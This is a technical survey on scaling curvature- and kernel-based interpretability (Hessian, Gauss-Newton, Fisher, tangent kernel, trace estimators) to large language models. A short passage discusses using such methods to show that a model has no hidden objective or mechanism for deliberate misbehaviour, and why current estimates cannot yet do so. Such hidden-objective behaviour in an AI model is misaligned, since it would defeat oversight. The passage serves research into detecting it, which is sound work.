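# Scaling curvature- and kernel-based interpretability to frontier models with randomized linear algebra

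## Curvature matrices, the tangent kernel and what they might reveal

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a collection of examples. Engineers choose the loss and the examples, but not the algorithm that the trained weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm from the network's internals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field and ask whether this kind of understanding makes AI systems safer.

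Much of this work studies activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on a given input. Other methods start from the weights. If a small change to some combination of weights spoils the predictions, the network has presumably learned to use that combination. Otherwise, the combination may be unused. Second derivatives of the loss measure this sensitivity, and so do inner products of the outputs' first derivatives. For a language model, the matrices of these values are far too large to write down, but randomized linear algebra can estimate their properties. How useful an estimate is depends a good deal on the matrix and the property being estimated.

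### The gradient, the Hessian and their relatives

Let θ stand for the list of P parameters and f(x; θ) for the network's m outputs on an input x. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its outputs are logits, one raw score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With yₙ the correct answer for example n, the loss over N examples is the average

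L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ).

For language models, ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. The gradient g = ∇L(θ) is a vector of length P, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as one parameter increases.

The Hessian H is the P × P matrix of second derivatives, with entries ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. For a small displacement d of the weights,

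L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

An eigenvector of H is a direction v that the matrix only scales, so that Hv = λv, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. If v has length one, λ is the curvature of the loss along v. It is large and positive where the loss curves sharply upward, near zero where the loss barely curves, and negative where the loss curves downward. H is symmetric, so it has P mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Its eigenvalues together are called its spectrum.

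The chain rule splits the Hessian in two. Write J for the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of every output on every example with respect to every parameter. It has Nm rows and P columns. Then

H = G + R, with G = (1/N) JᵀQJ and R = (1/N) Σₙ Σⱼ (∂ℓₙ/∂fⱼ) ∇²fⱼ(xₙ).

G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, again P × P. The matrix Q in the middle is Nm × Nm and has one m × m block per example, which contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) shows that G is also the Hessian of the same loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation at the current weights. For a convex loss such as squared error or cross-entropy, G has no negative eigenvalues, whereas H often does.

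R, the residual term, multiplies the error on each output by the network's own second derivatives. This error is f − y for squared error, and the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer for cross-entropy. R therefore vanishes when the network fits every example exactly, or when the outputs depend linearly on the weights. *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (2024) gives very wide networks as a nearly linear case. An ordinary language model meets neither condition, so how well G approximates H has to be tested empirically. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 150 million parameters, then restarted training from saved checkpoints with the network replaced by its linearization. The linearized network predicted the real loss for up to another 10% of the training budget from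 late checkpoints, but failed almost immediately from the earliest ones.

The Fisher matrix F describes predictions instead of errors. It is the P × P average

F = (1/N) Σₙ E[∇log p(y|xₙ) ∇log p(y|xₙ)ᵀ],

where the expectation runs over labels y drawn from the model's own probabilities. Moving the weights by d changes the model's output distribution by about ½ dᵀFd, measured in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard gauge of how far one distribution lies from another. Martens shows that F equals G for squared error, and also for cross-entropy provided that the softmax counts as part of the loss and not of the network. He also shows that F is the Hessian one would get with labels drawn from the model, where H uses the real ones. It follows that F and H can be close even if no single prediction is certain: the residuals average out to the extent that the model's probabilities match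 the true frequencies.

Putting the real labels into the Fisher formula yields a different matrix. With gₙ for the loss gradient on example n alone, the gradient covariance is

C = (1/N) Σₙ (gₙ − g)(gₙ − g)ᵀ,

also P × P. Without the subtraction of the mean it becomes (1/N) Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ, which machine-learning papers call the empirical Fisher matrix. The names are a trap here. In the statistics literature, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) sets out, "empirical Fisher" can mean what machine-learning authors call simply the Fisher. Martens complains that people often pass off the version with real labels as the Fisher or even the Gauss-Newton matrix, though in general it equals neither. It is popular because ordinary training already computes most of what it needs.

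### One Jacobian, multiplied two ways

The empirical tangent kernel, or eNTK, compares examples instead of parameters. Its entry for output i on input x and output j on input x′ is the inner product of two parameter gradients, ∇fᵢ(x)·∇fⱼ(x′). A large positive entry means that a small gradient step that raises one output will also raise the other. The kernel comes from a theory of very wide networks, whose weights hardly move in training. The empirical version is computed from a real network's actual weights and doesn't assume any particular width. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) treats it as an N × N × m × m array for N inputs and m outputs, which flattens into a square matrix of side Nm. This matrix is K = JJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian.

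For the squared loss ½(f − y)², Q is the identity, so G is (1/N) JᵀJ. The kernel is JJᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JᵀJ. Suppose JᵀJv = λv with λ and v nonzero. Multiplying both sides by J gives JJᵀ(Jv) = λ(Jv), and Jv is nonzero because its squared length is λ times that of v. So λ is also an eigenvalue of JJᵀ, and swapping J and Jᵀ in this argument proves the converse. The nonzero eigenvalues of G are therefore those of the kernel divided by N.

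Each parameter-side eigenvector v with a nonzero eigenvalue also corresponds to a data-side eigenvector, Jv. The vector v has P entries and specifies a combination of weights, while Jv has Nm entries and assigns a number to each output on each example. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) describes the two matrices as having the same non-null subspace. This is useful shorthand, but the subspaces can't literally be the same because their vectors have different lengths. One decomposition of J can therefore be used to find both which weights matter and which examples belong together.

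For cross-entropy loss, *Exact Gauss-Newton Optimization for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives the matrix Q from the softmax probabilities, with the block diag(p) − ppᵀ for an example with probability vector p. G then shares its nonzero eigenvalues with a weighted kernel instead of JJᵀ. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) gives this kernel as Q^½JJᵀQ^½, up to the factor 1/N.

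The weighting reduces the contribution to G of examples on which the model is confident. With two classes, the one nonzero eigenvalue of an example's block is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives one class 99%. Confident examples are therefore weighted about 25 times less than undecided ones in G, but keep their full weight in the plain kernel. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows the effect in image-classifier experiments. Under cross-entropy, the top eigenvalues of G and the Hessian fell near the end of training, while the top eigenvalue of JᵀJ, which omits the weighting, rose throughout. Dating a change in the network by G would therefore give a different answer from dating it by JᵀJ.

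### An example with two weights

A network with two weights and one output is enough to see how H and G can part company. Let f = w₁·w₂, with squared loss ½(f − y)² on one example, at the point w = (1, 1). The Jacobian is the single row (w₂, w₁) = (1, 1), so

G = JᵀJ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]].

This matrix has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1), where both weights grow together, and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1), where one grows as the other shrinks. The kernel JJᵀ is the single number 2, which matches the matrix's nonzero eigenvalue.

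The second derivatives of f form the matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]], and the residual is f − y = 1 − y. Hence H = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + (1 − y)·[[0, 1], [1, 0]]. For y = 3 that comes to [[1, −1], [−1, 1]], whose eigenvalues are 0 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). G and H have identical spectra and exactly exchanged directions. The eigenvalues for several targets, with the direction (1, 1) first and (1, −1) second, are:

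| Target y | Residual | G | H | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2, 0 | 3, −1 | 2, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 8, 0 |

Matching spectra are therefore no evidence that the underlying directions match. Nor is a flat direction of the Hessian necessarily unused. In the row for y = 3, the Hessian is flat along (1, 1), but the output changes fastest in that direction. Rescaling the two weights would also change these eigenvalues without changing the function. The empirical Fisher ranges from 0 to 8 at the same weights because it scales with the squared error.

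H and G differ in this network even though it has no activation function, although Martens writes that they coincide for networks with piecewise-linear activation functions wherever H exists. The extra curvature comes from multiplying one weight by another, which happens in every network with more than one layer.

### Why nobody stores the matrix

A model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes each, the entries take four million terabytes, or half that using the matrix's symmetry, while the model's weights take 4 gigabytes. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) note in *PyHessian* that the number of operations needed to compute the whole spectrum exactly grows with the cube of the matrix size. For this Hessian, that means on the order of 10²⁷ operations, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second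 about 30,000 years.

Working with the kernel, whose size depends on the number of examples and outputs rather than parameters, only partly solves the memory problem. Lin considers a case with 1,000 examples, 100 million parameters and 100 output classes. The kernel would take 40 gigabytes, but the Jacobian used to compute it would take 40,000. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of 100 classes, the kernel alone would take about 10,000 terabytes.

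These matrices can be multiplied by vectors without being formed. For a fixed vector v, differentiating the number gᵀv with respect to the weights gives Hv, and similar methods exist for G, F and K. An algorithm that uses a matrix only through such products is called matrix-free. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Curvature Matrices Should Be Democratized via Linear Operators*, built a software library around this idea.

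Choosing v at random helps. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, explain that any fixed set of vectors misses the important directions of some matrix, whereas a random vector almost surely overlaps with every direction to some degree. A modest number of products with random vectors is enough to estimate the sum of the eigenvalues, their distribution, or the leading eigenvectors. Many of these estimates are accurate to only a few digits, but they can be computed for large models. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated Hessian spectra for open language models of up to 100 billion parameters. Other researchers shrink the matrix first, for instance by compressing the Fisher matrix layer by layer with a method called K-FAC.

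### Circuits, ablations and three kinds of claim

Interpretability researchers explain models in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of model components that interventions have shown to carry out a computation together. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs, which process each position separately. The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs and measures how much the prediction changes. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that the result depends on the replacement value, and that ablating one component can miss a role that several components share.

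Ji and colleagues also spell out why curvature should have anything to do with circuits. If a component carries much of a computation, then more of the output depends on its weights, so displacing those weights should raise the loss faster, just as removing the component's output should do more damage. That is plausible but not automatic. Curvature describes an infinitesimal nudge at the current weights, and an ablation is a large jump away from them. Still, curvature needs no replacement value and no prior guess about the circuit, and a program can compute it for every component at every checkpoint. This is a large part of its appeal. (The same group relates curvature to the local learning coefficient, roughly a count of the weight directions that the data pin down.)

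People hope to draw three kinds of conclusion from these matrices, and an estimate good enough for one can be useless for another.

**Claims about where a computation sits** attribute some ability to particular weights, components or groups of examples. One example is Lin's conjecture that the top eigenvectors of the tangent kernel line up with features the network has learned. Such claims need accurate eigenvectors, or at least an accurate division of the total curvature among components. Eigenvectors are more sensitive to small errors than eigenvalues are. In the two-weight example, raising y from 1.99 to 2.01 moves each eigenvalue of H by only 0.02, from 1.01 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.01, yet the leading eigenvector rotates by 90 degrees. When two eigenvalues are close together, a small error in the matrix can thoroughly mix their eigenvectors, and then only the plane the two span is meaningful.

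**When it forms.** The evidence is a change in some curvature quantity between training checkpoints. A constant bias cancels when checkpoints are compared, but random error does not. If two estimates each have an independent error of 5%, their difference has an error of about 7% of the original quantity, which can hide a real change of 3%. Reusing the same random vectors and data at every checkpoint helps, and Ji and colleagues share their random directions across checkpoints. This does not correct for a poor choice of matrix, which matters because G and JᵀJ have opposite trends late in training under cross-entropy.

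**Safety arguments would benefit most from being able to show that a behaviour is absent.** *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers the claim that a model has no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly, and judges that formally proving nontrivial properties of large, general systems is well beyond current methods. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that behavioural tests do not settle the matter either, because they constrain a model's output in the test environment but leave open what it represents internally, such as a hidden objective.

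To show from curvature that a model lacks a mechanism, an analyst would have to tell a very small eigenvalue from zero. A mechanism that operates on one example in a million contributes to G with a weight of one in a million, however strong its effect on that example, and a mechanism that no example in the data activates may contribute nothing. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) could not distinguish small eigenvalues from zero for a model with 70 billion parameters. Nearly all of the estimated spectrum was in one peak close to zero, at about 0.01 in one run and about 0.000001 in another, while the largest eigenvalues in magnitude were around 80,000. Single-precision arithmetic is accurate to about one part in ten million, or roughly 0.01 for an eigenvalue of 80,000, so anything smaller than that could be a rarely used mechanism or rounding error.

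## Multiplying by a matrix too large to store

Matrix-free methods spend nearly all their computing time on matrix-vector products. Granziol and Juarev timed the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates eigenvalues from a series of these products, and found that everything else added less than 2% to the computing time.

### Four products

Libraries such as PyTorch can compute products with J and Jᵀ without forming J itself. They record a program's operations and apply the chain rule to them, either backward or forward. A backward derivative takes a vector u with one entry per output and returns Jᵀu, which has one entry per parameter. Ordinary training gets its gradient this way. A forward derivative takes a direction v in weight space and returns Jv, the rate at which each output changes as the weights move along v.

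Programs usually compute the Hessian product Hv with two backward passes. The first computes the gradient g, while the library records the operations that produced it. The program then takes the inner product gᵀv, a single number, and differentiates it with respect to the weights θ. Since v is constant, the derivative with respect to θᵢ is Σⱼ (∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ)vⱼ, which is entry i of Hv. This method is often called Pearlmutter's trick, after a 1994 paper by Barak Pearlmutter.

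The two-weight network f = w₁·w₂ illustrates this. For the target y = 3, the gradient is g = (w₁w₂ − 3)·(w₂, w₁). With v = (1, −1), the inner product gᵀv is (w₁w₂ − 3)(w₂ − w₁). Its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ at w = (1, 1) are 2 and −2, so Hv = (2, −2) = 2v, which matches the eigenvalue of 2 along that direction.

The Gauss-Newton product is Gv = (1/N) JᵀQJv, which the program computes from right to left. A forward derivative gives u = Jv. The program then multiplies u by Q, one example at a time. With cross-entropy loss, an example's block of Q is diag(p) − ppᵀ, and its product with that example's part of u is p∘u − p(pᵀu), where ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so the program never has to form the block. A backward derivative then applies Jᵀ. In the two-weight network, moving along (1, −1) leaves the output unchanged to first order, so Jv = 0 and Gv = 0. When F equals G, the same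 calculation gives the Fisher product.

The gradient covariance C looks harder, because its definition contains a separate gradient gₙ for each example. A thousand of these for a billion-parameter model would fill 4,000 gigabytes. Rearranging the sum avoids storing them:

Cv = (1/N) Σₙ (gₙᵀv) gₙ − (gᵀv) g.

Each gₙᵀv is one number, the rate at which the loss on example n changes along v, and a single forward derivative computes all N. The program then weights each example's loss by its number, held constant, and takes one backward derivative of the total. Dangel and colleagues, in *Position*, do the equivalent in their library curvlinops by defining a loss whose Gauss-Newton matrix is the empirical Fisher matrix and reusing the code for Gv. Their version is uncentred, so computing Cv requires subtracting (gᵀv)g. For a language model, the user must also choose whether an "example" is a token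 or a whole sequence. This choice changes C, because a sequence's gradient combines those of its tokens, but it changes G by at most a constant factor.

The kernel product Kv = J(Jᵀv) applies the two derivatives in the opposite order, and v now has one entry per output per example. A backward derivative turns v into a direction in weight space, and a forward derivative computes how every output changes as the weights move in that direction. Lin accumulates the products over small batches. The sum Jᵀv must cover the whole dataset before the forward derivative can start, so each kernel product takes two passes through the data.

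With a large vocabulary, v becomes very long. Lin shortens it using the unembedding matrix U, which maps the network's last internal layer to the logits. The Lanczos iteration runs on a kernel built from that layer, suitably weighted by UᵀU, and recovers the same nonzero eigenvalues. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and an internal width of 1,000, this makes the vectors 50 times shorter. The relation covers gradients that reach the logits through the last internal layer. The direct effect of changing U adds a separate term.

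### What the products cost

Yao and colleagues put the cost of Hv at one backpropagation, which is too low. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, counted the matrix multiplications in a linear layer, the kind of layer that dominates a transformer's running time. An ordinary gradient takes three, one on the way forward and two on the way back. Hv by double differentiation takes nine. Applying the same rule to the other products gives:

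| Product | Derivatives | Multiplications per linear layer | Cost in gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hv | backward, then backward again | 9 | 3 |
| Gv | forward, then backward | 5 | 1.7 |
| Cv | forward, then backward | 5 | 1.7 |
| Kv | backward over all data, then forward | 6 | 2 |

*Rod Flow* (2026) instead computes Hv as a forward derivative of the gradient calculation, and estimates that this takes roughly as much compute as two gradients. The total is again nine multiplications, three for the gradient and six for its derivative, so the estimate seems to leave out the gradient itself.

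Measured time and memory use are higher. On a 124-million-parameter language model and an image classifier, Dangel and colleagues found that Hv took 4.5 to 5.5 times as long as a gradient and 3 to 4.5 times the memory. Gv needed less than Hv, but more than half as much. Part of the gap comes from their software, which builds forward derivatives out of backward ones and does not compile the code. They cite tests in JAX, another differentiation library, in which Hv took 2 to 4 times as long as a gradient and 2 to 3 times the memory.

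Most of the extra memory holds intermediate results, which take less space with smaller batches. H, G and the uncentred part of C are averages over examples, so their products with a vector can be added up batch by batch. The vectors v and Hv stay the same size regardless of batch size, and for a billion parameters each takes 4 gigabytes in single precision.

### Attention kernels and sharded weights

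Attention compares tokens with one another, so each attention head produces an n × n table of scores for a sequence of n tokens. FlashAttention and similar fused kernels compute this table in small tiles in the GPU's fast on-chip memory and never write out the whole table. The differentiation library treats such a kernel as a single operation with a hand-written first derivative, and PyTorch's fused kernels don't provide a second derivative.

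A program that needs Hv therefore has to fall back on plain attention, which does write out the tables. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) used plain attention, as did Granziol in HessFormer. *Nexus* (2026) calls exact products prohibitive in practical pretraining, citing the attention kernels and the memory overhead in distributed training.

The attention half of that objection has weakened. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, September 2026) presents a fused kernel for the exact second derivative. This was difficult because the calculation uses two summary numbers for each row of the score table, and one depends on the other. Computing them in turn and then using them would take four sweeps over the table. But both numbers enter the later formulas linearly, so the kernel can accumulate uncorrected sums and correct them at the end of the row. It therefore takes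 only two sweeps and passes only two numbers per token from the first to the second.

On one attention layer of the size used in GPT-2 Small, plain attention ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU at 8,192 tokens, while the new kernel reached 262,144. The gain for a complete model is smaller because the other layers also take time and memory. For Llama 3.2 1B at 4,096 tokens, the time for a full second-order step fell from 653 to 247 milliseconds, and peak memory fell from 152 to 40 gigabytes. Givans and colleagues tested models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, which fit on a single GPU, so the tests do not address the problem of weights distributed across GPUs.

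Large models usually run under a scheme such as fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which gives each GPU a slice, or shard, of every weight matrix. The GPUs briefly assemble a layer's full weights when they need them. After the backward pass, they sum their gradients and each keeps only its own slice of the result. Granziol points out that the library doesn't record this step for differentiation, and that the software then clears the stored gradient. A second derivative computed by backpropagation therefore has no path back to the weights.

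HessFormer avoids sharding by putting whole layers on different GPUs. Each GPU computes its part of gᵀv, one GPU adds up the parts, and the second differentiation proceeds as usual. To check the layout, Granziol trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model both on one GPU and across four, and the losses differed by about one part in a million. But while one layer runs, the GPUs that hold the other layers sit idle. Granziol reports 20 Hessian-vector products at three hours each on eight GPUs, or 480 GPU-hours.

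### Subtracting two gradients

Granziol and Juarev give up the second derivative altogether. They estimate Hv from the change in the gradient between two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

Each GPU adds its slice of εv to its slice of the weights, and the model computes a gradient over the data. Each GPU then subtracts twice that amount, the model computes a second gradient, and the GPUs restore the weights. Subtracting the second gradient from the first and dividing by 2ε gives an estimate of the Hessian times v, already split across the GPUs. Sharding and fused attention still work because the model computes only first derivatives. The two gradients take six multiplications per linear layer instead of nine. The GPUs exchange no more data than they would for two training gradients, apart from perhaps a single number to normalize v.

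The price is a new source of error, which depends on ε. A Taylor expansion of the two gradients gives

∇L(θ ± εv) = g ± εHv + (ε²/2)s ± (ε³/6)t + …,

where s and t are the second and third derivatives of the gradient along v. Subtraction removes g and s. Dividing by 2ε then leaves Hv + (ε²/6)t, so the truncation error grows with the square of the step.

Rounding pushes the other way. A computer stores each gradient with a relative error of about ε_mach, the precision of its number format. For a small step the two gradients are nearly equal, and their difference is small, but the rounding errors remain and the division by ε magnifies them. The total error is roughly

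E(ε) ≈ (ε²/6)‖t‖ + (ε_mach/ε)‖g‖.

Setting the derivative of E to zero gives (ε/3)‖t‖ = (ε_mach/ε²)‖g‖, and hence

ε* = (3 ε_mach ‖g‖/‖t‖)^(1/3).

The best step scales as the cube root of ε_mach, and the smallest achievable error scales as ε_mach^(2/3). In float32 (single precision), ε_mach is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and Granziol and Juarev give a best step of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² and a typical error of 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, ε_mach is about 0.004, and they give a best step of about 0.1 and an error of about 10⁻².

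These figures assume that ‖g‖ and ‖t‖ are around one, and the errors are absolute. If Hv has length 0.01, an error of 0.01 is as large as Hv itself.

### How wide the usable window is

Granziol and Juarev tried several step sizes on Pythia-160M, an open language model, using a thousand documents from its training data. At ε = 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the estimated Hessian spectrum had a few large eigenvalues well separated from the rest. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², these eigenvalues disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Someone who had tried only 10⁻⁵ or only 10⁻² could have concluded that the model has no directions of unusually large curvature.

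The window of usable step sizes is lower than the theory predicted, since 10⁻² is at the top of the predicted range for float32 and was far too large. If truncation and rounding of the gradients were the only errors, a best step of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ would mean that ‖t‖ is some ten thousand times ‖g‖. The general formula would still hold at that ratio, but the rule-of-thumb step sizes would not work.

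The formula also omits the error from rounding the shifted weights, which matters when the step is small. A random unit vector with 160 million entries has a typical entry of 8 × 10⁻⁵, so a step of 10⁻⁵ moves a typical weight by 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Float32 numbers near 0.02 are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, and a weight of that size rounds back to its original value if it moves by less than half that gap. This may be why the large eigenvalues vanished at a step of 10⁻⁵.

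This rounding problem gets worse with model size, because a unit vector spread over more weights moves each of them less. Granziol and Juarev used ε = 10⁻⁴ for their spectrum of a 120-billion-parameter model. A random unit direction then moves each weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even in float32 most weights near 0.02 would round back to their original values, though much smaller ones would still change. The method would in effect measure curvature along a different direction from the intended one. In bfloat16, numbers near 0.02 are about 10⁻⁴ apart, and even the suggested step of 0.1 would move a typical weight in a billion-parameter model by only 3 × 10⁻⁶.

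Other experiments also support testing the step size on the model being studied. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) compared finite differences with automatic differentiation on GPT2-Large in bfloat16. Steps that were too small failed because the perturbation was rounded, but an intermediate range worked. The position of that range depended heavily on model size and precision. The test scored only the direction of a first derivative, which is easier to estimate than Hv. *Derivative Computation in PINNs* (2026) found no usable step in bfloat16 for small networks that solve physics equations; the best step was about 0.3, comparable to the whole range of the inputs.

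Automatic differentiation has no step size to choose, but it also loses accuracy in low precision. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) compared bfloat16 with float32 on image generators of 0.6 and 2 billion parameters and found much larger relative errors in the forward derivatives than in the outputs. These derivatives were with respect to time, not weights, but Gv and Kv depend on the same kind of calculation.

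### Is the product exact?

Granziol and Juarev describe their products as exact. That is fair in one sense: the method uses the whole Hessian, whereas K-FAC and similar approximations discard the interactions between layers (which the same paper finds to be large). It is not exact as a calculation of Hv. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the difference of gradients equals

(1/2ε) ∫ H(θ + tv)v dt, with t running from −ε to ε,

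which is the average of the Hessian product along a short line through θ. The paper does prove an averaging theorem, with weights that peak at the centre and fall to zero at the ends. But that theorem concerns a difference of three loss values, not the difference of two gradients that the algorithm computes. For gradients the weights are uniform, and the truncation error is twice as large at the same ε.

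In the two-weight network with y = 3 and v the unit vector along (1, −1), the true product is 2v. The finite difference gives (2 + ε²/2)v, which is 2.005v at ε = 0.1 and 2.5v at ε = 1.

The finite difference averages the Hessian along a line in the direction of v, so the points it averages over change with each new vector. Strictly speaking, the products don't all come from a single matrix, although the Lanczos algorithm assumes they do. With a well-chosen step the discrepancy should be small, and an average over nearby weights may even be suitable for predicting the effect of a finite change. "Full-Hessian finite difference" would be a more accurate name than "exact".

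### Speed and software

Granziol and Juarev computed one finite-difference product on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model in 12.4 seconds with one GPU and 2.16 seconds with eight, which is 5.74 times as fast. On a 32-billion-parameter model, going from one eight-GPU machine to two made the product 1.8 times as fast.

They also compared their method with HessFormer on a 32-billion-parameter model using eight GPUs. Their method took 22 seconds with a batch size of 80, and HessFormer took 90 seconds with a batch size of 32. Because the batch sizes differ, the fourfold gap is only a rough guide. If each time covers a single batch, the gap per example is about tenfold. HessFormer also leaves GPUs idle and turns off fused attention, so the comparison shows the advantage of the complete system and doesn't isolate the effect of finite differences.

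An analyst who needs only a single number for curvature may not need matrix-vector products. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) proposes "critical sharpness", which takes fewer than ten forward passes to compute once the direction of the training update is known. It does not provide eigenvectors or a spectrum.

The choice of software depends mostly on the matrix and the size of the model. Curvlinops covers the most matrices (the Hessian, Gauss-Newton, Fisher and empirical Fisher matrices, and K-FAC) and can pass them to the eigenvalue routines in the scientific library SciPy. It can also compute the loss, the gradient and a product twice and check that they match, which helps catch randomness that would change the matrix from one product to the next, such as dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training). Its largest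 published benchmark uses a model with 124 million parameters. Yao and colleagues' PyHessian handles only the Hessian, and estimates its top eigenvalues, trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues) and spectral density. They tested it on image classifiers. HessFormer also handles only the Hessian, but it works with the Transformers library and has run on a model with 70 billion parameters within a single machine.

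## Estimating traces and spectra from random probes, and the accuracy guarantees

Multiplying a vector by a large model's Hessian takes as much compute as several gradients, so analysts want to learn as much as possible from each product. The simplest quantity to estimate is the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, which measures total curvature. Below, A is any symmetric n × n matrix, such as the Hessian or the tangent kernel.

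### Hutchinson's estimator

Draw a random vector ω whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Compute Aω, then the inner product

ωᵀAω = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ωᵢωⱼ.

The expected value of ωᵢωⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of the estimate is the sum of the diagonal entries, tr A. This makes the estimate unbiased, and averaging over s independent probes makes it more precise. Most papers call this Hutchinson's estimator, after a 1989 paper, although Girard published the method in 1987.

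The variance is easiest to find for Gaussian probes. Rotating a Gaussian vector doesn't change its distribution, so one can use the eigenvectors of A as coordinates. The estimate then becomes Σ λᵢzᵢ², where the zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Each zᵢ² has variance 2, so one probe gives a variance of 2Σλᵢ², or 2‖A‖_F², where ‖A‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of A. Averaging s probes divides this by s. The standard error relative to the trace is then

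√(2/(s·r)), with r = (tr A)²/‖A‖_F².

The number r is an effective rank. It equals n if all the eigenvalues are equal, and 1 if only one is nonzero. A single probe has a relative error of 141% for r = 1, 14% for r = 100 and 0.0045% for r = 10⁹. The size of the model affects this error only through r, so a larger model isn't necessarily harder to measure.

The Hessian's positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace but not in ‖A‖_F. The two-weight network with target y = 0 has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so r = 2²/10 = 0.4, which is impossible for a matrix without negative eigenvalues. When the trace is close to zero, relative error is not a useful measure of accuracy.

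Other probes can do better. If each entry of a probe is +1 or −1 at random, the diagonal of A contributes no error, and the variance is 2/s times the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. In the two-weight network with y = 3, one probe gives the estimate (ω₁ − ω₂)², which is 0 or 4 with equal probability and averages to the correct trace of 2. With probes drawn uniformly from a sphere, the variance depends only on how far the eigenvalues are from their mean. Epperly and colleagues prefer either of these to Gaussian probes for estimating a trace. They advise against probes with a single nonzero entry, which for a network would mean measuring the curvature of one weight at a time.

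Two variations are useful for interpretability. Setting ω to zero outside one component's weights gives the trace of that component's diagonal block, and so its share of the total curvature. And using the same probe at two checkpoints gives

ωᵀH₂ω − ωᵀH₁ω = ωᵀ(H₂ − H₁)ω,

which is Hutchinson's estimate for the matrix H₂ − H₁. Its error depends on how much the Hessian has changed, and not on how large the Hessian is.

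### When Hutch++ and XTrace are worth it

The error of Hutchinson's estimator falls as 1/√s, so one more decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many products. In the worst case, with r = 1, a relative error of ε takes 2/ε² products. Hutch++ reduces this to about 5/ε for matrices without negative eigenvalues.

Hutch++ multiplies A by t random vectors and orthogonalizes the results, which gives a matrix Q whose columns roughly span the leading eigenvectors. It then splits the trace into

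tr A = tr(QᵀAQ) + tr((I − QQᵀ)A(I − QQᵀ)).

The part inside the span takes t more products and no further sampling. Hutchinson's estimator uses s new probes to estimate the rest. The large eigenvalues, which cause most of the variance, are now in the part that the algorithm computes directly. Each remaining eigenvalue is small. If ρ eigenvalues are larger than a given one, it can't exceed tr A/ρ, because otherwise those ρ would add up to more than the trace. Epperly and colleagues use this to prove a relative error of at most 1/√(sρ) with t = 2ρ + 1. Setting s and ρ both to about 1/ε therefore gives a relative error of at most ε with at most 5/ε + 7 products in total.

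For ε = 0.01, Hutch++ guarantees this accuracy with 507 products instead of 20,000. But Hutchinson's estimator takes only 2/(rε²) products, where r is the effective rank, so it needs fewer than 507 when r is above about 40. At ε = 0.1, it needs fewer than Hutch++ when r is above about 4.

The actual gain from Hutch++ can be much larger than its guarantee. For example, a matrix with ten eigenvalues of 100 and a billion of 10⁻⁶ has a trace of 2,000, half from each group, and an effective rank of 40. With 41 probes, Hutchinson gives an error of about 3.5%. Hutch++ with t = 20 and a single probe also takes 41 products, but it captures the ten large eigenvalues almost entirely, which reduces the error to about 0.002%.

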